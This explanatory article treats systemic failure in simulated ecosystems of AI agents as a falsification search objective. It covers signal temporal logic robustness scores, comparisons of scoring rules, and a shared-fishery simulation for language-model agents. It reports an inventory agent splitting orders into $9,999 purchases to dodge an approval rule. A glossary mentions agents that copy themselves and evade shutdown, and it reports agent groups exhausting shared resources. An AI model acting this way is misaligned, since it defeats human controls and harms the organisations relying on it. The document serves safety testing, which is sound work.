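# Specifying systemic failure as a search objective for simulated agent ecosystems

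## What a failure search needs from a specification

An agent ecosystem is a group of AI agents, often with different owners, that act in a shared environment and affect one another. Examples include pricing agents on an online marketplace and office agents that all draw on a single metered service. A *systemic failure* occurs when the group as a whole fails, for instance by using up a resource or freezing a market, although no single agent malfunctions. Before releasing agents, developers can run them in simulation and let a program called a *falsifier* change the conditions from run to run until the system fails. Engineers developed this technique for cars, aircraft and other software-controlled machines.

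A falsifier has to detect a failure when one occurs, and it needs some sign of progress towards one before then. Both come from the *specification*, a precise statement of how the system should behave. Any run that violates it counts as a failure. "The market should not freeze" is too loose because a program can't compute from it whether a run went wrong. Someone has to decide which quantity matters, how low is too low, and for how long, and these decisions determine which failures the search can find.

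### Why agents that pass their tests can fail together

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with an invented retail company. One agent manages inventory, and its target is to have products in stock when customers order them. Another manages cash flow, and its target is to tie up as little money as possible in unsold goods. The inventory agent detects that a product sometimes sells out and orders three months of buffer stock. The cash-flow agent detects the idle money and delays purchase orders. The inventory agent then marks every order as critical, the cash-flow agent starts to require the finance chief's approval for anything above $10,000, and the inventory agent splits its large orders into purchases of $9,999. By the end, both agents still meet their targets, but the company has lost its bulk discounts,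 swings between empty shelves and overstock, and is no longer profitable.

Testing either agent alone would have revealed nothing, because it would not have produced the conditions in which the harm appears. The order-splitting begins only after the delays, and the delays begin only after the buffer stock. Neither agent's target includes profit.

The example is limited to one company. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to agents from many organisations and to the open internet. They point out that interaction failures need time to emerge and spread, so question-and-answer tests will generally miss them. They recommend putting all the agents in a sandbox, in the configuration planned for deployment, and letting them interact over many rounds.

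Both reports come from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, and both list what can go wrong. The 2025 list has six entries: errors that pass from agent to agent, messages that the receiver misreads, blind spots shared by agents built on similar models, agreement that grows because agents defer to one another, wrong assumptions about what other agents know or intend, and the mixed motives in the retail example. The 2026 list is much longer and sorts failures of interaction into the four families below. The right-hand column, which is not part of the Institute's list, suggests what a simulation could measure for each family.

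| Family | Failure modes | What a simulation could record |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Misread messages, within one organisation or between several | Share of handoffs in which sender and receiver act on different terms |
| Propagation and contagion | Cascading errors, false consensus, drift of shared understanding, leaks of private data, malicious instructions that copy themselves | Share of agents that hold the error or carry the instruction |
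| Strategic and incentive failures | Deceptive bargaining, overuse of a shared resource, price collusion | Units left in the resource; price relative to a competitive market |
| Infrastructure and environment failures | Agents drawn onto channels outside the governed system; many agents reacting to one signal at the same moment | Share of customers who switch supplier per hour; size of price swings |

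The glossary of the 2026 report also covers agents that copy themselves and evade shutdown, a single party posing as many, and populations that show goals no member has. Other entries cover the human practices around the agents, such as review that cannot keep up with the volume of decisions.

Some of these failures are much easier to measure than others. The simulator already counts the units left in a resource, but it has no measure of drift in shared understanding, where the agents' common vocabulary and records slowly stop matching the facts. A tester has to invent one before searching for that failure.

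### The search loop

*Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Zhang, Ernst and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard form of the problem. The tester has a specification and a model that turns an input signal into an output signal, and must find an input whose output violates the specification. For an agent ecosystem, the model is the simulator with the agents inside it.

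A case from Reid and colleagues' 2026 report is small enough to follow through. A company gives its agents a fixed pool of credits for an online service and resets the pool once a day. No agent has an incentive to save credits. Together they can empty the pool well before the reset, and then every task stalls, including the tasks of agents that used little. A search for that outcome could run like this:

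1. The falsifier chooses a *disturbance*, which may be a shock, a starting condition, a parameter, a message or anything else that the tester allows it to vary. Here it sets how many tasks arrive in each hour.
2. The simulator runs the agents for one day under that disturbance.
3. The simulator records a *trace*, the value of each measured quantity at each time step. Here the trace is a list of 24 numbers, the credits left at the end of each hour.
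4. A scoring program reduces the trace to a single number, the *objective*. In the convention that Zhang and colleagues follow, a low score means that the run came close to failure and a negative score means that it failed.
5. The falsifier compares the score with earlier ones and chooses the next disturbance. The loop repeats until a negative score turns up or the budget for simulations runs out.

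The falsifier needs only each disturbance and the trace it produces, not access to the model's internals. This suits an ecosystem whose agents belong to different owners and run on models that nobody can inspect in full.

Most of the skill in a failure search is in choosing the next disturbance. The simplest method is hill climbing, which changes the last disturbance slightly and keeps the change if the score went down. It fails when the score has several local minima, because the search settles in a shallow one and misses the real failure. Zhang and colleagues address this with a two-layer search, which they illustrate using a car model with two inputs, throttle and brake. They divide the run into equal stretches of time, hold the inputs constant within each stretch, and split each input's range in half, which gives four regions per stretch. Five stretches give 4⁵, or 1,024, possible sequences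 of regions. The upper layer picks a sequence, and the lower layer uses hill climbing to find exact values within it.

The upper layer picks a region by adding two terms. The first grows as the best score found in the region gets closer to failure, and the second grows the less often the search has visited the region relative to its neighbours. A constant sets the balance between them, which determines how long the search stays in a promising region before trying a neglected one. In experiments on automotive benchmarks, this approach could improve performance, especially in finding rare violations. Other methods change the objective as well as the search. Adaptive stress testing, for example, also takes into account how likely a disturbance is.

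A single violation is enough to show the designer that the system needs work. An unsuccessful search that covered the space of disturbances widely gives some confidence that no failure exists there, but it cannot rule one out.

In Zhang and colleagues' definition, one input yields one output. Language-model agents, unlike the car model, can behave differently across runs that start from exactly the same state, as Reid and colleagues (2026) stress, so evaluators need repeated runs. The falsifier then has several scores for one disturbance, and the tester must choose whether the objective is their average, the worst score, or the share of runs that failed. Using the average steers the search towards conditions that are bad most of the time, while using the worst score steers it towards conditions under which disaster is possible, perhaps only once in a hundred runs.

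### Statements about time

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for statements about measured quantities over time. Its smallest statements compare a quantity with a threshold, as in "credits > 0". Larger statements join smaller ones with "not", "and" and "or", and with three operators for time. Each of these can carry a window [a, b], counted in time steps from the present one:

- **always[a, b] φ** is true if the statement φ holds at every step in the window.
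- **eventually[a, b] φ** is true if φ holds at one step in the window or more.
- **φ until[a, b] ψ** is true if ψ holds at some step in the window and φ holds at every step before that.

"Until" is the basic operator, and "eventually" and "always" are defined from it. "Eventually φ" abbreviates "true until φ", and "always φ" abbreviates "not eventually not φ", which means there is no step at which φ fails.

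For the pool of credits, a tester might write

(credits > 0) until[0, 24] reset,

which requires that the pool hold out until a reset that comes within 24 hours. Operators can also sit inside one another. The formula

always[0, 22] eventually[0, 2] (credits ≥ 50)

requires that any three consecutive hourly readings include at least one of 50 or more. A dip of two hours satisfies it and a dip of three hours violates it. This is how a formula can separate a passing shortage from a lasting one, a distinction that "the pool should not run low" leaves open.

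### From a verdict to a score

In its original form, STL only determines whether a trace satisfies or violates a formula. This is enough to recognise a failure but doesn't help a search move towards one, because nearly every run at the start gets the same result. *Robustness* replaces that result with a number. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), a paper on a software library that computes robustness, describes it as an approximate distance between the observed behaviour and the boundary of the set of behaviours that satisfy the formula. In the paper's example, a controller's output should always stay at or below 1.1. One run satisfies this with a robustness of +0.048, which is how close the output came to the limit. Another violates it with a robustness of −0.198, because the output exceeded the limit by up to 0.198.

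The rules for computing the score use little more than minimum and maximum. Write ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of φ at step t:

| Statement | Robustness at step t |
|---|---|
| x > c, or x ≥ c | x(t) − c |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| always[a, b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| eventually[a, b] φ | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |

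The score of an "and" is the smaller of its two parts' scores, because both parts must hold. "Always" takes the smallest score in the window, because its condition must hold at every step, while "eventually" takes the largest, because one step is enough. The rule for "always" also follows from its definition as "not eventually not", since negating every score, taking the largest, and negating the result gives the smallest original score. For "until", each step in the window gets the smaller of ψ's score at that step and the lowest score of φ at any earlier step. The robustness is the largest of these values.

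Take a shared stock, of fish or of anything else, and the specification "the stock is always at least 20". Here are three runs of five steps each:

| Run | Stock at steps 0 to 4 | Stock minus 20 | Verdict | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | 100, 90, 82, 75, 78 | 80, 70, 62, 55, 58 | satisfied | 55 |
| Narrow escape | 100, 70, 45, 26, 31 | 80, 50, 25, 6, 11 | satisfied | 6 |
| Collapse | 100, 60, 30, 15, 0 | 80, 40, 10, −5, −20 | violated | −20 |

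Suppose the falsifier has so far found only the comfortable run and the narrow escape. The verdict is "satisfied" for both, so it gives no reason to continue from one disturbance rather than the other. The scores of 55 and 6 show that the disturbance that brought the stock down to 26 is the better place to start the next attempt, and a somewhat harsher version of it may well produce the collapse.

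The same runs illustrate the remaining rules. The formula "eventually[2, 4] (stock ≥ 40)" requires at least one reading of 40 or more in the last three steps, and the highest reading sets the score. In the narrow escape, those readings are 5 above, 14 below and 9 below 40, so the score is 5. In the collapse, the highest reading is 10 below, so the score is −10. Joining this formula to the original one with "and" gives the smaller of their two scores, which is 5 for the narrow escape (from 6 and 5) and −20 for the collapse. "Not" reverses the sign of a score, so "it is not the case that the stock is always at least 20" scores −6 on the narrow escape and 20 on the collapse.

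Robustness has a property called *soundness*, which means that a trace satisfies the formula if its score is positive and violates it if its score is negative. Falsification by optimisation depends on this link, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The search uses only the score, so without soundness the optimiser could lower it for days and end with a run in which nothing had gone wrong.

A score of exactly zero doesn't show whether the specification holds. For example, a stock that falls to 20 and then rises again scores zero under both "at least 20" and "more than 20", but it satisfies only the first.

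Soundness links the sign of the score to the verdict, but it doesn't determine how the score changes as the disturbance changes. In a system with a tipping point, the stock might stay at 75 or above until the disturbance reaches a certain strength, then fall to zero under a slightly stronger one. The score would stay at 55 or above and then jump to −20. All of these scores are sound, but the positive ones give no warning of the collapse. How useful the score is to a search therefore depends heavily on how the tester computes it from the formula, and using the minimum and maximum is only one way to do so.

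Soundness holds only relative to the formula, which may not express what the tester had in mind. Tests of language models that translate English requirements into formal languages give some evidence of how often this happens. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers specify, verify and enforce the safety of such agents, reports that on a benchmark for a planning language, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote grammatical output 96.1% of the time but correct output only 24.8% of the time. For a temporal logic, a tool from 2023 reached 44.4% accuracy without human clarification and 86.11% with it. These models are old by now, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. Whatever the rate, a wrong formula looks exactly like a right one, and a search that finds no violation of it gives false assurance.

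### Formulas and aggregate metrics

A tester can also use an *aggregate metric* instead of a formula. This is a number computed over the whole population, such as total welfare (the sum of all participants' payoffs), the amount of work completed, or the share of agents affected by an error. The falsifier can minimise or maximise the metric directly, so the tester does not have to choose a threshold. In many systems, any threshold would be hard to defend.

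However, the metric has no built-in threshold between success and failure. Suppose the falsifier minimises the average stock over the run. The collapse in the table above has an average of 41, while a run with the readings 100, 25, 25, 25, 25 has an average of 40. The falsifier would rank the second run as worse, although its stock never went below 20 and the resource survived. The formula reverses the order, giving −20 for the collapse and 5 for the depleted but stable run. A falsifier that follows the average will use its search budget to lower stocks generally, and it may never cause a collapse.

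In other cases, the formula distinguishes less than the average does. Suppose a resource can refill after it runs out, as the pool of credits can, and a run has the readings 100, 0, 60, 80, 90. Its robustness is −20, the same as that of the collapse, because "always" depends only on the lowest reading. The average is 66 for this run and 41 for the collapse, so it does separate a short outage from a lasting one. A nested formula like the one about three consecutive readings could separate them too, provided the tester thought of the distinction beforehand.

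Metrics that sum payoffs across a population ignore how those payoffs are distributed. Ten agents with a payoff of 10 each have a total welfare of 100, and so do ten agents of which one receives 91 and the others receive 1 each. A search that minimises total welfare treats the two outcomes as equal.

Aggregate metrics and formulas work well together. If the simulator computes the metric at every time step, the metric becomes part of the trace, and a formula can refer to it. For example, "the share of affected agents always stays below 0.3" covers the whole system, as an aggregate metric does, and draws a clear line between success and failure, as a formula does. The tester then has to justify the threshold of 0.3.

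### What existing specifications for language-model agents cover

Research on language-model agents already uses temporal logic heavily. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, 13 use it, more than use any other formal basis. Most of these use linear temporal logic, an older logic related to STL that describes true-or-false facts at successive steps and has no numerical thresholds. A typical formula forbids data access in any state where the agent has not authenticated itself. One system, AgentVerify, also uses computation tree logic, which covers the different futures that branch from a state. Two studies use STL, both for translating requirements for robots and other physical systems from English. Another study, ProbGuard, which the survey classifies under probabilistic methods, uses a probabilistic logic to bound the chance that an agent reaches an unsafe state.

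Nearly all of these properties concern one agent's plan, namely which tool it may call, in what order, and after which check. Only two of the studies verify systems of several agents: AgentVerify and a study of robots that divide up factory work, whose formulas rule out collisions and wrong orderings. Both model the whole system as a single automaton, a machine that moves through one sequence of states. Neither treats the agents as separate parties that act at the same time and respond to one another, which is the kind of interaction that caused the problem in the retail example.

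The gap has a mathematical reason. Model checking, the usual method in this literature, examines every state that a system can reach, and combining the agents into one concurrent system puts the problem in a harder complexity class. No general algorithm exists for some questions about what a group of agents can jointly bring about when they cannot observe one another's internal state. A falsifier avoids these difficulties by examining only the traces it has simulated, but it therefore cannot prove that the system is safe.

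The survey's counts are approximate. Its main search ended in May 2026, and a repeat search in September found ten relevant studies that the first had missed and one published since. Even so, a tester who wants to search for systemic failure will find formal languages ready for use but very few formulas about populations to copy. Better examples come from fields where whole systems have long been known to fail, such as fisheries, banking, cloud computing and road traffic. Each specification can be judged by which failures it lets a search find and which it leaves out.

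## Turning a temporal logic formula into a score

The scoring rules in the previous section, which use minimums and maximums, define *min-max robustness*. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes it as the most common choice in testing and monitoring, and *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) also uses it.

Taking the minimum discards information. If a formula joins two requirements with "and", a run that satisfies them with margins of 8 and 2 scores 2. A run with margins of 3 and 2 also scores 2, although it is closer to violating the first requirement. Many proposed scores keep more of this information. *A General Framework for Robust Quantitative Semantics of Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven scores, including min-max, by running one search program on the same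 formulas under each score and counting the simulations it needed to find a violation.

### The eleven scores

The baseline is the *constant* score, which is 100 for every run that satisfies the formula and −100 for every run that violates it.

The *additive* score changes the rule for "and". It combines two positive margins x and y into 1/(1/x + 1/y), which gives 1.6 for margins of 8 and 2 and 1.2 for margins of 3 and 2. It adds two negative margins together. The *product* scores multiply the margins instead, giving 16 and 6 for the same two pairs, and for "always" they multiply the margins at all time steps. The two product scores, Sum-Product and Max-Product, differ in their rule for "or". *Sum-Min* keeps the minimum for "and" and "always" but adds up the positive margins for "or" and "eventually", even though one positive margin is enough to satisfy either.

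*Smoothed* scores are meant for optimisers that follow the slope of the score, which have trouble with the kink in the minimum and maximum wherever one margin overtakes another. A common substitute for the maximum of a and b is (1/β) ln(e^(βa) + e^(βb)), where a larger β gives a closer approximation. *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (Haghighi, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2019) introduced the *cumulative* score for steering vehicles, which combines this substitute with addition over time. In the paper's example, two signals enter a target range within ten steps and both get 1 from min-max, but the one that stays in the range longer has a cumulative score of 7.5 and the other has 2.5. Chen and colleagues added two smoothed scores of their own, SmoothRect (a smoothed min-max) and Smooth-1 (a smoothed Sum-Product).

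The last two are TeLEx, adapted from a tool that learns formulas from examples of good behaviour, and MinOnly, which uses the minimum everywhere, even for "or".

### What the comparison found

The five benchmarks are a car that must not exceed 100 mph, an engine controller that must keep the mixture of air and fuel within a range, a projectile that must miss a small area, and two vehicles that must steer clear of an obstacle. Chen and colleagues made sure each had a violation to find. The search program used the Nelder-Mead method, which moves a small set of trial points by comparing their scores. It could run up to 500 simulations per benchmark, or 1,000 for the harder of the two steering tasks.

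| Score | Car speed | Fuel mixture | Projectile | Steering | Harder steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 65 | 43 | 26 | 55 | 352 |
| Constant | 205 | 63 | 127 | 178 | 560 |
| Additive | 65 | 43 | 26 | 55 | 365 |
| Sum-Min | 65 | 43 | 26 | 55 | 365 |
| SmoothRect | 65 | 43 | 26 | 55 | 352 |
| TeLEx | 205 | 43 | 348 | 358 | 352 |
| Sum-Product | 397 | 63 | 359 | 53 | 560 |
| Max-Product | 397 | 63 | 359 | 53 | 560 |
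| Smooth-1 | 397 | 63 | 359 | 173 | 560 |
| Cumulative | none found | none found | none found | none found | none found |
| MinOnly | none found | none found | none found | none found | none found |

The constant score needed 1.5 to 5 times as many simulations as min-max, which is a large difference if each simulation involves thousands of calls to a language model.

Four scores tie on the first four benchmarks, largely because of how they are defined. As long as the car stays below 100 mph, min-max, additive and Sum-Min all equal the smallest gap between its speed and the limit. They differ only once the car breaks the limit, which ends the search. SmoothRect replaces each positive margin x with x·e^(−1/x), which rises whenever x rises, so it ranks all runs in the same order as min-max. Nelder-Mead only compares scores, so it takes the same steps under both. The ties are therefore weak evidence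 that these scores are interchangeable. They could perform differently on a formula with more uses of "or" and "eventually", or with an optimiser that follows slopes, which Chen and colleagues did not test.

The product scores had a numerical problem. A margin of 50 at each of 182 time steps gives a product too large for standard double-precision arithmetic, while a margin of 0.2 at each step gives a product that rounds to zero in fewer than 500 steps. Runs that hit the same limit get the same score, so the search has no more guidance than it would with the constant score. On two of the benchmarks, the product scores needed exactly as many simulations as the constant score.

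TeLEx's score suits learning formulas from examples. The learner should favour a formula that its examples only just satisfy, so the score is high near the boundary and falls as the margin grows. With the settings in the experiment, a margin of 1 scores 0.36 and a margin of 10 scores 0.10. A falsifier that minimises this score can therefore drift towards the run with the larger margin, which is the safer one.

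Chen and colleagues also repeated part of a comparison by Lidén Eddeland, Miremadi and Åkesson (2020), *Evaluating Optimization Solvers and Robust Semantics for Simulation-Based Falsification*, using nine tasks on a car model, with ten runs per score and at most 300 simulations per run. On task AT1, the constant score failed in all ten runs, while min-max succeeded in eight and Sum-Min in nine. With so few runs, the difference between eight and nine could easily be chance. On the other eight tasks, most runs succeeded under every score. On one of these, the constant score needed fewer simulations than min-max, with an average of 8.1 compared with 34.1.

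The original study is larger, with 50 runs for each combination of score and search program, and found the same gap on AT1. With the constant score, three search programs found no violations in any run and the fourth found one in 6% of runs, while with min-max the programs found one in 52% to 100%. However, on a task with a line of cars following one another, min-max did worse than uniform random sampling, which found a violation in 36% of runs. With min-max, the four programs found one in 8%, 10%, 10% and 32% of runs. One of them, which spreads its samples widely, went from 10% with min-max to 54% with the constant score. Min-max seems to have led the searches away from the violations on this task. A tester can notice this only by running a random search alongside the guided one.

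None of these experiments involved a population of agents. The benchmarks are mostly vehicles, engines and projectiles, where a little more throttle usually gives a little more speed. Agents that react to one another can shift suddenly from one pattern of behaviour to another, so the best score for a car may work poorly for them. Even for machines, Chen and colleagues found no score that was best everywhere, and they advise designers to try several. The reasons two of the scores found nothing apply more generally, because they follow from how those scores are defined.

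### Scores that hide a violation

Chen and colleagues give each formula a positive part, which is zero or above, and a negative part, which is zero or below, and add the two to get the score. The score is sound, meaning its sign never contradicts the verdict, if the rules for combining parts meet some simple conditions. When every requirement must hold, the positive part has to be zero if any of its inputs is zero. The minimum and the product meet this condition, but a sum does not. When one requirement is enough, the positive part has to be zero only when all its inputs are zero, so a sum is allowed.

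The cumulative score has a sum in a place where the conditions forbid it. Chen and colleagues show the effect with three readings, x = 1, 3, −5, and the formula

not ((x ≥ 0) until[0, 2] (x − 2 ≥ 0)).

The part in brackets requires x to stay at 0 or above until it reaches 2. This happens at step 1, where x is 3, so that part is true and the whole formula, which negates it, is false. A sound score would be negative or zero.

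The positive part of a negation is the negative part of the bracketed formula with its sign reversed. For each step, the cumulative score takes the smaller of the negative part of "x − 2 ≥ 0" at that step and the lowest negative part of "x ≥ 0" up to that step.

| Step | x | Negative part of "x − 2 ≥ 0" | Lowest negative part of "x ≥ 0" so far | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
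| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −5 | −7 | −5 | −7 |

Adding the last column gives −8, so the positive part of the whole formula is 8. Its negative part is −1, so a run that violates the formula scores 7. The 0 at step 1 means the "until" succeeded there. One success is enough to satisfy it, but the sum still adds the penalties from the two steps where it did not succeed. Chen and colleagues propose taking the largest value in the column instead of the sum. The positive part is then 0 and the score is −1, the same as with min-max.

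The same fault affects "always", which is defined using "until". In the run from the previous section, a stock that should always be at least 20 falls from 100 to 60, 30, 15 and 0. Ignoring the smoothing, the cumulative score is the sum of the margins, 80 + 40 + 10 − 5 − 20 = 105. The healthy start outweighs the collapse, and a longer healthy start would outweigh it by more. In the experiment, the cumulative scores changed during the search but stayed positive, and Chen and colleagues suggest that unsoundness may be the cause.

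This result is not a fair test of the original proposal, because Chen and colleagues' framework derives "always" from "eventually", which Haghighi and colleagues state their score does not allow. Haghighi and colleagues also exclude formulas with a negated "eventually" and note that no soundness theorem covers the negative part. The five failures are a good reason not to put the score into a falsifier unchanged, but they show little about its use in steering vehicles.

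MinOnly is sound, and it failed for the opposite reason. For "always", its positive part is the minimum of a set of numbers that includes zero, so every run that satisfies the formula scores zero. Its negative part is zero unless the run violates the requirement at every step. The collapsing stock violates it at only two of five steps, so it also scores zero. A car that starts from rest can't exceed 100 mph at every step, so no input would have produced a negative score. Chen and colleagues confirmed that the score stayed at zero throughout the search.

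A tester can guard against an unsound score with little extra work by also computing the plain verdict for every trace and stopping at the first violation, whatever the score. The score may still guide the search badly, but it can no longer make the tester miss a failure that the search has reached. If the score is stuck at zero, this check would catch a violation only if the search found one by luck.

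### How units decide which limit the search tries to break

Specifications for agent ecosystems often combine quantities in different units. Suppose a queue must always stay below 10,000 requests, and welfare, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, must stay above 0.3. At the worst moment of a run, the queue holds 6,000 requests and welfare is 0.5. The margins are 4,000 and 0.2, so the score is the smaller of the two, 0.2. If the queue grew to 9,999, its margin would be 1 and the score would still be 0.2. The score therefore can't guide the search toward runs where the queue is fuller until the queue reaches its limit.

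Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification*, call this the *scale problem*. With "or", which takes the larger margin, the queue margin would hide the welfare margin instead. The "or" case is common because "if A, then B" means "not A, or B", and most industrial specifications have that form. Their example requires a car's speed to be above 20 whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute. The engine margin is in the thousands, while the speed margin is in the tens. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour would turn the 4,000 into 240,000 and make the imbalance worse.

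Dividing each margin by its threshold removes the units, but the score then depends on how each requirement is worded. The queue's margin becomes 4,000/10,000 = 0.4 and welfare's becomes 0.2/0.3 = 0.67, so the queue now sets the score. But welfare above 0.3 is the same requirement as a welfare loss below 0.7, and with that wording welfare's margin is 0.2/0.7 = 0.29, so welfare sets the score again. The same runs count as failures under all three versions of the score, but the scaling determines which limit the search tries to break, and therefore which failure it finds first, or finds at all before its budget runs out. The scaling also determines how changes in the two margins compare. A thousand requests count as much as 0.03 of welfare under the first wording and 0.07 under the second.

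Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini measured how much this matters. One of their specifications requires a car's speed to stay below a limit and its engine to stay below 4,780 revolutions per minute. They multiplied the speed and its limit by various factors, which changes only the units. In one version of the task, the falsifier Breach found a violation in 15 of 30 runs with the original units, in all 30 with a factor of 0.01, and in none with a factor of 10.

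A careful tester might have multiplied speed by 10 to put it on a similar scale to engine revolutions. Across five versions of the task, this rescaling cut the average from 11.2 successes in 30 runs to 0.4. No input could push this engine past 4,780 revolutions, but after the rescaling the engine often had the smaller margin, so Breach used its simulations on a limit it could not break. Equal scales help only if both limits can be broken, which the tester usually doesn't know before the search.

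Their own method uses hill climbing to lower one requirement's score at a time, instead of combining the two margins. In each round it usually picks the requirement whose score has fallen by the larger fraction of its starting value, and occasionally picks the other. The units cancel in that fraction, so rescaling has almost no effect. On the five rescaled versions where Breach averaged 0.4 successes, this method averaged 27.6. It handles only two requirements at a time. For an "and" inside "always", a tester can get a similar effect by running a separate search for each limit, because breaking either one violates the whole formula.

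This shortcut doesn't work for "or", where a run has to break both requirements at the same moment. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini handle this by scoring one requirement only at the moments when the run already violates the other. A tester who wants to find a full queue and low welfare in the same hour needs a similar method. Sato, Waga and Hasuo (2020) address a related problem, searching for an input that meets several conflicting requirements at once. They argue that the usual rules for "and" and "or" are poorly suited to finding trade-offs between the requirements.

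### Long failures as well as deep ones

For a plain "always" formula, min-max robustness does not depend on how long a shortage lasts. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification* (Akazaki and Hasuo, 2015) introduces AvSTL, which extends STL with averaged versions of its temporal operators.

Suppose a pool of credits must reach 50 at some point in five hourly readings. One run has the readings 10, 60, 60, 60, 60 and another has 10, 10, 10, 10, 60. The largest margin above 50 is 10 in both, so min-max gives both a score of 10. The averaged "eventually" takes the best positive margin so far at each step and averages these values. They are 0, 10, 10, 10, 10 for the early recovery, which scores 8, and 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 for the late one, which scores 2. A falsifier that minimises the average will continue its search from the late recovery, where a slightly harsher disturbance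 may produce a pool that never recovers. The score also depends on how far the pool rises above 50, so a late recovery to only 55 would score 1.

Like the cumulative score, an average can hide a violation because an earlier surplus offsets a later shortage. Akazaki and Hasuo avoid this by keeping the positive and negative parts separate. They also prove that a violation of the averaged formula is a violation of the original one, up to the exact end of the time window.

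For "always", they keep the ordinary operator over the original window and add an averaged one over a period after it. In one of their tests, a car must not reach fourth gear within four seconds. A car is either in fourth gear or not, so min-max gives the same score to every run that satisfies the formula. (A count of affected agents has a milder form of this problem because it changes in whole steps.) The averaged part covers the period from four to ten seconds. A run that reaches fourth gear after nine seconds scores 0.83, and one that reaches it after five seconds scores 0.17. The search can use this difference to identify which run came closer to breaking the rule.

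The search failed in all 20 trials of this task with the ordinary formula, but succeeded in 17 with the averaged part. On a task where the search had to keep the engine below 2,000 revolutions per minute for 40 seconds, successes rose from 32 to 81 out of 100. On a third task, about changing gear again too soon, they rose from 2 to 12 out of 20. Averaging did not help when the car had to exceed 85 km/h within ten seconds at low engine speed, as both versions succeeded in 12 of 20 trials. All of these tests used the same model of an automatic transmission.

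The tester also has to choose where the extra window ends. In the gear example it ends at ten seconds, so a car that reaches fourth gear after eleven seconds gets the same score as one that never does. In an agent ecosystem, a collapse may build up over days. If the window were too short, the search would get no guidance until it found a run that collapsed close to the deadline.

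## Resource collapse: a shared fishery

Failure is relatively easy to specify in a shared fishery because the simulator already tracks the number of fish. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a fishery for language-model agents in a simulation called GovSim. The arithmetic is simple enough that we can work out by hand how the same run would rate under different scoring rules.

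### The rules and the measures

Five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch, and the simulator carries out the five choices simultaneously. If the agents ask for more fish than are in the lake, the simulator assigns the fish ton by ton at random until none are left. The agents then learn what each of them caught and discuss it in ordinary language. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. A run lasts twelve months, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, the resource collapses and fishing ends. Each agent aims to maximise its own long-run income. Two other versions, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

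Write h(t) for the stock at the start of month t. The *sustainability threshold* f(t) is the largest total catch that leaves the next month's stock at least as large as this month's:

f(t) = max { x : g · (h(t) − x) ≥ h(t) }

The growth factor g is 2, so f(t) is half the stock. A full lake can supply 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent.

Piatti and colleagues describe each group with six measures. In the table, n is the number of agents, rᵢ(t) is agent i's catch in month t, and D is the sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all ordered pairs of agents.

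| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Survival time m | largest t with h(t) > 5 | Months that began with a usable stock |
| Survival rate q | runs with m = 12 ÷ all runs | Share of runs that lasted |
| Total gain Rᵢ | sum of rᵢ(t) over all months | One agent's catch over the run |
| Efficiency u | 1 − max(0, 12·f(0) − total catch) ÷ (12·f(0)) | Total catch as a share of 600 tons, up to 1 |
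| Equality e | 1 − D ÷ (2n · sum of all Rᵢ) | One minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality |
| Over-usage o | number of catches with rᵢ(t) > f(t) ÷ (n·m) | Share of catches above the threshold |

Using several measures at once comes from research on agents that learn by trial and error. In *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model of Common-Pool Resource Appropriation*, Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017) scored populations of such agents on efficiency, equality, peace and sustainability. They defined sustainability as the average time at which the agents collected their rewards. Piatti and colleagues also use several measures, because no single number can track the whole state of a system in which the agents' interests partly conflict.

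A falsifier that minimised efficiency would favour groups that fish too little over groups that exhaust the lake. A group that empties the lake in the first month catches 100 of a possible 600 tons, an efficiency of 17%, while a group that never fishes has an efficiency of zero and a full lake.

### How the groups fared

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues ran the fishery five times with each of 16 models. With 11 of the models, the fishery collapsed in every run, and eight of those emptied the lake in the first month every time. Only GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o lasted twelve months in all five runs, with efficiencies of 91% and 59% respectively. Across all three versions of the game, GPT-4o had the highest survival rate, at 53.3% of runs.

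Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery simulation with eight of the original models, running each three times. Each model succeeded or failed as it had in the original study. Among models new to the game, DeepSeek-V3 sustained the fish stock almost perfectly, while groups of GPT-4o-mini agents emptied the lake in the first month.

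Many of these results changed when the instructions included an extra sentence warning the agents that the stock will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount. With this sentence, GPT-4o-mini's survival time rose from one month to twelve. *Reproducibility Study* (Silverio, 2026) found that the benefit came mainly from the number in the sentence, although Piatti and colleagues had intended the sentence as a moral principle, a prompt to ask what would happen if everybody acted the same way. The study also found that some recent small models, notably a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, can sustain the stock, which only large models had done in the 2024 results. Whether the agents know the threshold is therefore one of the conditions to vary in a failure search, since a group that passes with the figure in its instructions may fail without it.

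### Collapse as a formula

With step 0 as the start of the first month, the collapse rule becomes

always[0, 11] (stock ≥ 5).

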